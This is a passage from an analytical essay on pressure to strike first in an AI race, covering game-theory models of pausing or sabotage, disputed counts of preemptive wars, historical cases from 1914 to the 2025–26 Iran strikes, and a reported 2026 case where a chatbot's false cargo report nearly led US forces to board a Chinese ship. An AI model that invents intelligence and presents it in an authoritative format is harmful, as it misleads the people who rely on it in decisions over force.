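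In this model, a leader that pauses reduces its own danger, whereas Tan's states face a rival that will deploy anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, ignorance was safest. Secrecy may discourage teams from gambling when they choose only once, but it protects cheaters when players can respond to each other.

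### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Losing control harms both states, and the harm can be many times larger than the value of a safe win. Pausing removes the risk.

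Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and uncertainty about how to build superintelligence is low:

- If the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, both will pause if each trusts the other to do so, but otherwise both race.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

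A clear lead changes the result. Suppose one state would win nine times out of ten if neither cut corners. If the disaster is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. If the disaster is worse than that, both pause. So the race is most dangerous when the two states are nearly even, because a small gain in speed is then most likely to decide who wins.

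Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would win the race. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of uncertainty, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In these formulas, a moratorium observed by both states still ends with one of them building superintelligence safely. A long ban that delayed the benefits, or a pause that left some risk in place, would be less attractive than the model implies.

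Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the danger as large enough to justify a pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but it does not show that any government thinks losing control of AI would be several times worse than losing the race to its rival. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates.

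### Sabotage and preventive war

Racing is not the only way to respond to a feared rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in a single round each does better to sabotage, so both do. (MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is a proposal to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent.)

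Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry less stable: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. The destabilizing effect of repeated play is surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish a breach. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, that threat works only if AGI is unlikely to arrive first. Root also finds that including risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, could give both countries a reason to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading.

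Patell and Guest model the decision to start a preventive war. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. The rival does not know whether the leading state is aggressive, and would gain from using its advantage to end the rival's independence, or restrained, and would gain nothing from doing so. War harms both states, but the rival prefers it to being dominated. Before the rival decides, the leader can send a costly signal that it means no harm.

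Spending money up front does not work as a signal of restraint. An aggressive leader gains even more from avoiding war than a restrained one, so it will spend as much as a restrained leader would. A penalty that falls on the leader only if it breaks its promise can work, provided the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from domination. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise and keep it, and the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. A penalty that large may be hard to impose, since a state with a decisive advantage might have very little to fear from others.

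Even a sufficient penalty can fail if the leader's government may change. The rival attacks if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If the rival would lose 30 from war and 100 from domination, any chance above 30 per cent is enough. The model assumes that the leader is certain to get its advantage. If the rival thought the chance of this was only 50 per cent, the same arithmetic would double the threshold to 60 per cent.

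### Assumed payoffs

The modellers choose these payoffs rather than measure them, and modest changes can reverse the result. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes. At a risk of 5 per cent, a joint pause between two equal states could last only if they thought the disaster at least 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times at 15 per cent. *Against racing to AGI*, which disputes that racing serves a state's interest, warns readers to look only at the order of the payoffs in its own matrices and give the specific numbers little weight.

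Seeing that a state is racing also does not reveal why it races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for the benefits, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest with the rival. Only the contest is preemption pressure, and a state with no fear of its rival could still race for the other two reasons.

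Most of the models also give both sides the same estimate of the danger, but real governments may disagree about it, and one government that doubts the danger can be enough to keep both racing. Suppose one country in the RAND matrix puts the harm from a disaster at 25 and the other puts it at 45. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer joint restraint, but if it knows its rival will race, it will race too, because it expects a payoff of 5 from racing and −35 from holding back alone.

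## Counts of preemptive and preventive wars

Counts of preemptive and preventive wars rest on historical records rather than assumed payoffs, but the totals still depend largely on judgements about why each war began. Counts for the period since Napoleon's defeat range from three to 26, partly because the lowest includes only preemptive wars and the highest also includes preventive ones.

### Three preemptive wars

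According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1815. They are the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Even this short list is disputed. Some scholars, including Scott Sagan, attribute the war of 1914 more to the great powers' loyalty to their allies than to a rush to strike first. RAND also counts 1914 as a preventive war, because German planners expected Russia to keep growing stronger for years. The political scientist Richard Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, accepts that China feared an American attack once American troops reached its border, but thinks that attack would almost certainly never have come. If Betts is right, China's attack was a mistake, but it can still count as preemption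 because preemption depends on what the attacker believed.

Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare because leaders, knowing that a crisis can create pressure to strike first, use diplomacy to avoid wars they do not want. RAND adds that governments planning aggression try to hide it, so their victims often see no attack to preempt. Betts thinks the main obstacle to preemption is that a state that sees its rival mobilise can rarely tell whether the rival means to attack or is itself afraid.

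The count alone does not show which of these explanations is right, and they have different implications for a future crisis. If diplomacy has kept the number of preemptive wars low, a crisis that left less time for diplomacy would be more dangerous than the record suggests. If secrecy has kept it low, better intelligence could produce more preemption. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, thinks that Reiter missed some cases and that the rarity of preemptive wars is little comfort because they have been so destructive.

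### Wars started by states that wanted no change

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) counts preemptive and preventive wars together because the available databases do not record how imminent a threat was. Its count covers 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties.

Lindley did not investigate the motives for each war separately. The method relies on two judgements already in the databases: which side first attacked in strength, and which side was "revisionist", meaning that it wanted to overturn the status quo. If a state that wanted no change attacked a revisionist one, Lindley assumes that it felt compelled to fight. This gives four groups of wars:

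| | Target was revisionist | Target wanted no change |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker was revisionist** | 9 wars, possibly preemptive or preventive | 53 wars, neither preemptive nor preventive |
| **Attacker wanted no change** | 15 wars, almost certainly preemptive or preventive | 2 wars, probably preemptive or preventive |

The 15 clearest cases make up 19 per cent of the total. Adding the 11 doubtful ones raises the share to 33 per cent.

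Lindley's best estimate, 29 per cent, comes from comparing the attackers' strength. In the 15 clearest cases, attackers averaged 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power, while revisionists that attacked states content with the status quo averaged 70 per cent. In the 11 doubtful wars, the average was about 52 per cent. Lindley calculates that eight preemptive or preventive wars and three others would produce roughly this average, which brings the total to 23 wars.

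This step assumes that frightened attackers are usually the weaker side. Some may be, but the point of a preventive war is to attack while still strong. In the earlier example, state A attacks when it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Many other mixtures of wars could produce the same average, so the range of 19 to 33 per cent is more informative than the single figure.

The method also misclassifies some wars. It counts the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive, which Lindley admits many analysts would hesitate to do. It does the same with Italy's 1911 attack on the Ottoman Empire, through which Italy acquired Libya. Lindley left the anomalies in, partly to avoid suspicion of tampering with the data, and saw no reason to think they favoured one result. Even if the errors cancel out in the total, they make the list unreliable for identifying which wars began out of fear.

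Lindley counts preventive wars as well as preemptive ones, but this does not fully explain why Lindley's total is higher than Reiter's. Only one of Reiter's three wars, that of 1967, is among Lindley's 15 clearest cases. RAND's list of eight preventive wars between great powers since 1792, which it describes as a consensus among most analysts, also differs sharply from Lindley's.

| War | Reiter: preemptive? | RAND: preventive war between great powers? | Lindley: preemptive or preventive? |
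|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia and Austria, 1866 | No | Yes | No |
| Prussia and France, 1870 | No | Yes, by Prussia | Yes, by France |
| Japan and Russia, 1904 | No | Yes | Yes |
| First World War, 1914 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second World War, 1939 | No | Yes, by Britain and France | No |
| Korea, 1950 | Yes, by China | Not on the list | Possibly |
| Israel and its neighbours, 1967 | Yes | Not between great powers | Yes |

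The disagreement over 1914 follows from the coding. Lindley's databases list Austria-Hungary as both the attacker and the only revisionist, and under this method that rules out fear as the motive. Many historians, however, think fear of Russia's growth was central to the German decision. A state that wants to change the status quo can also fear what will happen if it waits.

The counts also depend on how each source divides conflicts into wars. RAND lists Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States, both in 1941, as separate preventive wars. In Lindley's data, they are part of a single war that Germany began in 1939, and China's intervention in Korea is likewise part of a war that North Korea started.

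The total would be much higher if attackers' own explanations were accepted. Betts observes that most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively, which would make preventive wars common.

Lindley also finds that such wars have become a larger share of all wars. Counting only the 15 clearest cases, the share rises from 15 per cent of wars up to 1900 to 30 per cent of those after 1945. But this rise is weak evidence of a worldwide trend, because the later figure comes from only seven wars, five of which were between Israel and its Arab neighbours or between India and Pakistan.

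### Attacks that never happened

To judge whether a rival will attack, a government needs to know how often a feared shift in power has led to war. None of these counts measures that, and Lindley's 29 per cent is only the share of wars that began as preemption or prevention. Calculating how often feared shifts led to war would also require a list of the shifts that passed peacefully. Lindley's sources give only a rough sense of how many dangerous moments end without a major war. One database contains about 2,300 disputes since 1816 in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, compared with 79 major wars.

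Lists of wars usually omit attacks that states considered and rejected. The superpowers never attacked each other during the Cold War, but a count of wars cannot show whether nuclear deterrence stopped them or whether neither would have attacked anyway.

RAND reports that states often pass up apparently good opportunities for preventive war. An attacker may get a reputation for aggression, which makes it harder to find allies and may unite other states against it. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if military advantage had been the deciding factor, Germany should have fought Russia much earlier than 1914, but that domestic pressures and concern for its reputation made this difficult. Randall Schweller found that democracies rarely start preventive wars, but RAND considers this increasingly doubtful in light of later research and the American-led invasion of Iraq.

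Counts of wars can also test the claim, associated with Jervis, that war is more likely when attack has the advantage over defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) compared periods of European history and found that war seemed to be less likely when changes in military technology and organisation favoured attack. From 1648 to 1789, wars were frequent, long and indecisive, which suggests that defence had the advantage. Between 1815 and 1914, they were rarer, shorter and more decisive, which suggests that attack did. This fits Fearon's argument that the prospect of total defeat makes leaders more cautious.

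Two other patterns support Jervis. Neighbours, who can attack each other more easily, have fought far more often than distant states. Peace between the major powers has also largely held since nuclear weapons appeared, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. Van Evera found that wars since 1815 largely followed Jervis's prediction, but he included diplomacy in his measure of the balance between offence and defence, so Britain's opposition to aggressors counted as an advantage for defence. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that peace is more likely when states try to keep it.

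Fearon's comparison also has a weakness, because it covers only a few long periods and much else changed between them. It still casts doubt on the simple prediction that a technology favouring attack, including AI, would make war more frequent.

Standard measures of power also do a poor job of capturing a sudden technological lead. The index Lindley used combines total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, and military personnel and spending. A state that built the first atomic bomb, or the first superintelligence, would barely rise on this index until the achievement affected its industry or budget.

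### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Data on nuclear programmes are closer to what a study of AI would need, because they concern a specific technology that could quickly change the balance of power and include some attacks that states considered but did not carry out. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

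In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann extends the survey to later cases and counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes. The targets were a German-controlled plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War and, later, facilities in Iraq, Iran and Syria. States seriously considered but did not carry out attacks on the programmes of at least six other countries: Israel, China, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

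Most of the attacks took place during ongoing wars, which makes them weaker evidence about prevention, since a state at war may bomb a nuclear plant as one target among many. Iraq's raids on an Iranian power plant in the 1980s, for example, were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. They excluded American missile strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites in 1993 and 1998, presumably because those grew out of the Gulf War.

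Attacks were more likely between states with a history of violent conflict, because that history made the attacker more afraid that its rival would use the bomb. They were also more likely when the target state had an authoritarian government. In Fuhrmann's survey, every attack on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy, although several democracies had considered or built the bomb.

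Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these results to Iran in January 2012. They judged an attack less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes. The attack therefore does not contradict the pattern, but it shows that the conditions can change within a few years.

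The statistical results were also evidence against the idea that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept severe consequences. But consequences matter more in Fuhrmann's account of individual decisions. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and India held back from attacking Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. The prospect of such consequences may therefore stop some attacks even if it does not reliably stop the most frightened states.

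A cross-national analysis presented by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of attack rose as it came closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, especially if it had a territorial dispute. Once it had them, the risk fell sharply, though not below that of states with no weapons programme. Bargaining theory predicts this pattern, because a rival has the most reason to attack just before the shift in power is complete. But states in dangerous disputes are also more likely to want nuclear weapons, so the programmes may not account for all the added risk.

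There is much less evidence on targets that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes American proposals in the 1950s to attack the Soviet Union, Soviet plans in 1969 to strike Chinese nuclear facilities, and a Libyan proposal to attack an Israeli nuclear plant after Israel's 1981 raid. None led to an attack. The only attempt in the survey was during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at the same Israeli plant and missed.

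An American attack on a Chinese AI programme would meet both conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified, since the two countries fought each other in Korea and China has an authoritarian government. A Chinese attack on an American programme would meet only the first. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, but the targets they studied had no nuclear weapons, so this finding gives little reason to expect either country to risk nuclear retaliation.

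## Decisions to strike or to hold back, 1914 to 2026

The counts differ on 1914 partly because German leaders had two deadlines in mind that summer, one about three years away that gave them a motive for prevention and another days away that gave them a motive for preemption.

### Germany in July 1914

The distant deadline was 1917, when Russia expected to finish a programme that would add close to half a million men to its peacetime army. French loans were paying for railways that would bring those men to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan relied on Russia mobilising slowly, because nearly the whole German army would first go west, beat France in about six weeks and then turn east. If Russia could mobilise almost as fast as Germany, the plan would fail.

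Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better. According to the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win one, and Jagow refused. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later conceded in private that the war had been preventive in a certain sense. This is strong evidence of a preventive motive, but Jagow wrote his account after Germany's defeat. Historians also dispute whether Bethmann's aide Kurt Riezler rewrote the July 1914 entries in his diary, a main source for the chancellor's fear of Russia.

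Germany's near deadline came from its mobilisation timetable. Moltke's plan required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising, so German mobilisation meant invasion almost at once. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not was a day lost from the six weeks. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, having cancelled the same order the night before, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. That day the Kaiser heard, wrongly, that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible. The year before, his staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign.

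But the politicians still made the decision, despite the timetable. Bethmann delayed German mobilisation until Russia had moved, because he wanted Britain and the German Social Democrats to see Russia as the aggressor. He would hardly have waited if he had thought every hour counted. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the statesmen of 1914 understood what mobilisation meant when they chose it. They disagreed about what to do, though. Early on 30 July Bethmann was pressing Austria to accept mediation, and later that day Moltke was urging the Austrians to mobilise against Russia.

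The larger dispute is over what Germany wanted. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that its leaders sought world power and accepted a general war to get it. Others think Bethmann took a calculated risk, hoping that Russia would back down and let Austria crush Serbia. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across all the governments involved. The fear that Russia would be invincible by 1917 fits each account. In Fischer's, it explains the timing of the war rather than its purpose, and in the calculated-risk account, it explains why Bethmann would gamble at all. It can't alone explain why Germany fought in 1914 and not in 1912, when Moltke already wanted to. Russia did not become invincible in 1917, and its monarchy collapsed that year, although the war did much to cause that.

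### The American nuclear lead, 1945 to 1954

The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, calls the Manhattan Project a preemptive race against a supposed German effort. In late 1944, American investigators learned from captured papers that the German effort was far behind, but the Manhattan Project continued.

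From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who saw a case for using the monopoly against Stalin before it ended. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, and his view helped keep the idea from being seriously considered. *Historical Trends on Preemption* offers several explanations for American restraint and identifies a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important.

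The United States also had a military reason to hold back. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender nor keep the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

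After the Soviet atomic test, American planners feared a date by which their rival would be much more dangerous, as German planners had feared 1917. NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950, estimated that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to do the United States serious damage. It still rejected preventive war, because a first blow probably would not be decisive and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. But it supported preemption, calling for American forces to strike first if the Soviet Union was about to attack.

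President Truman's government publicly enforced the distinction. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

The military case for attacking was strongest a few years later. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about a hundred. Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that year about choosing the moment for war, and in May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would betray the country's principles.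 Eisenhower also objected, telling a group of officers that June that victory would leave them a starving, ungoverned region from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asking what the civilised world would do about it. By the end of the year, official policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

The effect of the moral aversion is hard to isolate because the United States always had practical reasons not to attack as well. While the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, the United States had too few to win quickly. By the time the United States had enough, the Soviet Union could destroy European cities and perhaps some American ones.

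### China's nuclear programme, 1963 and 1964

An attack on China's nuclear programme would have been much smaller. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev avoided the question. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed this episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), found that American officials studied options ranging from sabotage by Chinese Nationalist agents to air strikes.

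Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most influential argument against an attack. In 1964 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risk. China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. An attack might delay the bomb by a few years, and planners could not be sure they had located all the important facilities. Johnson rejected the first premise behind preemption pressure, that the rival's gain would be decisive, so his case did not depend on whether an attack would work.

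President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. They also approached the Soviet Union again, and the Soviet ambassador replied that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. Intelligence analysts had forecast in August that China would probably not test before the end of the year, but it tested on 16 October.

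Johnson was then less than three weeks from an election and campaigning as the candidate of restraint, so politics may have shaped the reasoning more than the documents show. Still, the forecast about China's behaviour held up, and within eight years an American president was visiting Beijing.

### Israel in 1967 and 1973

RAND treats Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 as the model case of preemption. The three-week crisis began in mid-May, when Egypt moved its army into the Sinai after a false Soviet warning that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt then expelled the United Nations force on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, which took so many people out of the economy that it could not keep them mobilized for months. Its air force also expected a huge advantage from attacking first, because Egypt's aircraft were parked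 in the open.

Before deciding on war, Israel's leaders sent the foreign minister to Washington, where President Johnson warned that Israel would be alone only if it decided to go alone. In late May 1967 the cabinet split evenly over going to war. By 4 June a new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had joined the government, Jordan had signed a pact with Egypt, and Israeli envoys had the impression that Washington would no longer object strongly. The next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a few hours.

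It is not clear that Egypt was about to attack Israel in June 1967, though Israel's strike is often called preemptive. The historian Michael Oren found that Egyptian commanders had planned an air offensive for late May but that Nasser called it off. American intelligence saw no sign of an imminent attack and expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded the Israeli forces, said in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Part of the pressure on Israel to strike came from a longer-term fear that its enemies would stop taking its threats seriously if Egypt got away with closing the Straits of Tiran.

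On 6 October 1973 Israeli leaders had better evidence of an attack but held back. Hours before it began, the army's chief of staff proposed an air strike. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it fired first. RAND uses the case to show that the political harm of striking first can outweigh even a considerable military advantage. Israel also now held the Sinai, so an Egyptian attack would fall on desert far from its cities. As Jervis would expect, this made it easier to wait. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

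### Osirak, 1981

Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Iraq would use a nuclear weapon to destroy Israel, and he did not think deterrence would stop Saddam Hussein. The target was Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Begin believed that it would start operating within months, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over the city. He also faced an election on 30 June and doubted that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would order the attack. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed it. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June.

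The raid succeeded completely as a military operation, but its wider effect proved hard to judge. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no organised programme to do so. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and international inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret uranium enrichment programme. It grew from a few hundred people to several thousand, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

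Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Enrichment was a slower and more difficult route than plutonium, and Iraq wasted much effort on it. Braut-Hegghammer accepts this but calls the effects mixed, since the raid made the technical problem harder and Saddam much more determined to solve it. Which effect was larger depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor, which nobody can observe. The Gulf War of 1991, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the inspections that followed finally stopped the programme.

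### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and called the attack preemptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months. By that account the danger was not yet imminent, so the attack was preventive rather than preemptive. The timing also favoured Israel, which had damaged Iran's air defences the year before and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

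The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day Israel attacked (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, writes that this would be enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. In March 2025, however, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that the intelligence agencies believed Iran had not decided to build a bomb. The Israeli and American governments were acting on what Iran could do, much as the German general staff had looked at what Russia would be able to do in 1917.

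Iran told the IAEA on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

President Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had obliterated the Iranian sites. The Pentagon's intelligence agency first estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Jakes reports that Trump's chief reason was once more to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials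 and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

The two campaigns did heavy damage. Reuters says Iran's known enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged in 2025, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that more nuclear facilities were hit in 2026. Even so, the officials and experts Jakes consulted in August 2026 thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. One of them, Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, said the capability was "largely still there".

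That may be too strong for the enrichment plants, but it is a reasonable worry about the uranium. The IAEA believes that much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, but cannot establish how much remains or where. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The attacks destroyed machinery but left the attackers unable to track the uranium, so a government deciding whether to attack again has less information than it had before the first attack. Trump has threatened several times to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

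Force has not produced a settlement so far either. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a memorandum in June 2026 under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In early December the talks were stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and American ships were blockading Iranian ports. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer thought an agreement was necessary, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

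### What separates the strikes from the restraint

According to RAND, a decision to strike first depends on how certain leaders are that the enemy will otherwise attack and how much better off they think they would be for striking first. Time affects both judgements, but a short deadline alone does not predict an attack.

| Case | Time leaders thought they had | Main cost they expected from striking | Decision |
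|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | About three years, then days | A war on two fronts that they hoped to win | Struck |
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Until about 1954 | Loss of western Europe, later nuclear retaliation | Held back |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Months | A wider conflict in return for a few years' delay | Held back |
| Israel and Egypt, 1967 | Days or weeks | Loss of American support | Struck after three weeks |
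| Israel, Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Hours | Loss of American support | Held back |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Weeks or months | Foreign condemnation | Struck |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Months, by Israel's public account | Iranian missile attacks | Struck |

The harm a state expected to suffer in a war explains these decisions better. In the attacks since 1945, the attacker thought that it could win quickly or that the victim could do it only limited harm. American leaders held back from attacking the Soviet Union, which could have taken western Europe. Germany in 1914 is the exception, because its leaders knew they were risking a war among great powers and some of them doubted that it would be short.

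Whether leaders believe they have an alternative to attacking also seems to matter. Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson thought they could contain or deter an enemy that had the bomb. Begin did not, and Moltke saw no way for Germany to live safely beside the stronger Russia he expected by 1917. But leaders who have decided to attack have a reason to describe the alternatives as hopeless, so the belief that there is no alternative may sometimes follow from the decision.

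Seven cases are too few to show which of these differences led states to strike or hold back. The 1967 and 1973 cases come closest to a controlled comparison because they involve the same state, enemy and ally, but the borders, the amount of warning and the government had all changed between them. All seven cases are also famous, so they probably underrepresent leaders who quickly dismissed the idea of an attack, since those decisions left little evidence for historians.

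The records are uneven too. Historians can read what Eisenhower's advisers told him in 1954, but for Iran they have mostly speeches, leaks and accounts by officials with a policy to defend. Even with complete archives, historians could not know whether Russia would have attacked Germany after 1917, or whether Iran would have built a nuclear weapon if nobody had attacked it.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

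During the war with Iran, American forces nearly acted on a threat that a language model had invented. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulating in the military that spring warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

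The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Readers apparently took it for conventional analysis because the format was familiar.

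The military prepared to intercept the ship. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's account that armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to two of its four sources, and that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

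One of the sources, all of them unnamed, said that the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Pentagon has not given its own version. Still, the episode resembles the attacks on mere suspicion that Debs and Monteiro describe. One analyst using a chatbot was enough to prompt the military to start acting, with a report that concealed how thin the evidence was.

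Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that people directly supervised the model throughout. They had time to check the report before anyone boarded the ship, but did so only at the last moment. According to Schuler, the military and the intelligence agencies still have no single standard for verifying what such systems produce.

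## Weapons limits broken, abandoned and kept under threat

A government that fears a rival's progress but decides against a strike can still speed up its own weapons programme or drop a rule that slows it. Both have happened often in arms races. But some governments kept a limit while fighting for survival, and in two famous races the rival was much further behind than people thought.

### Two races against rivals that were far behind

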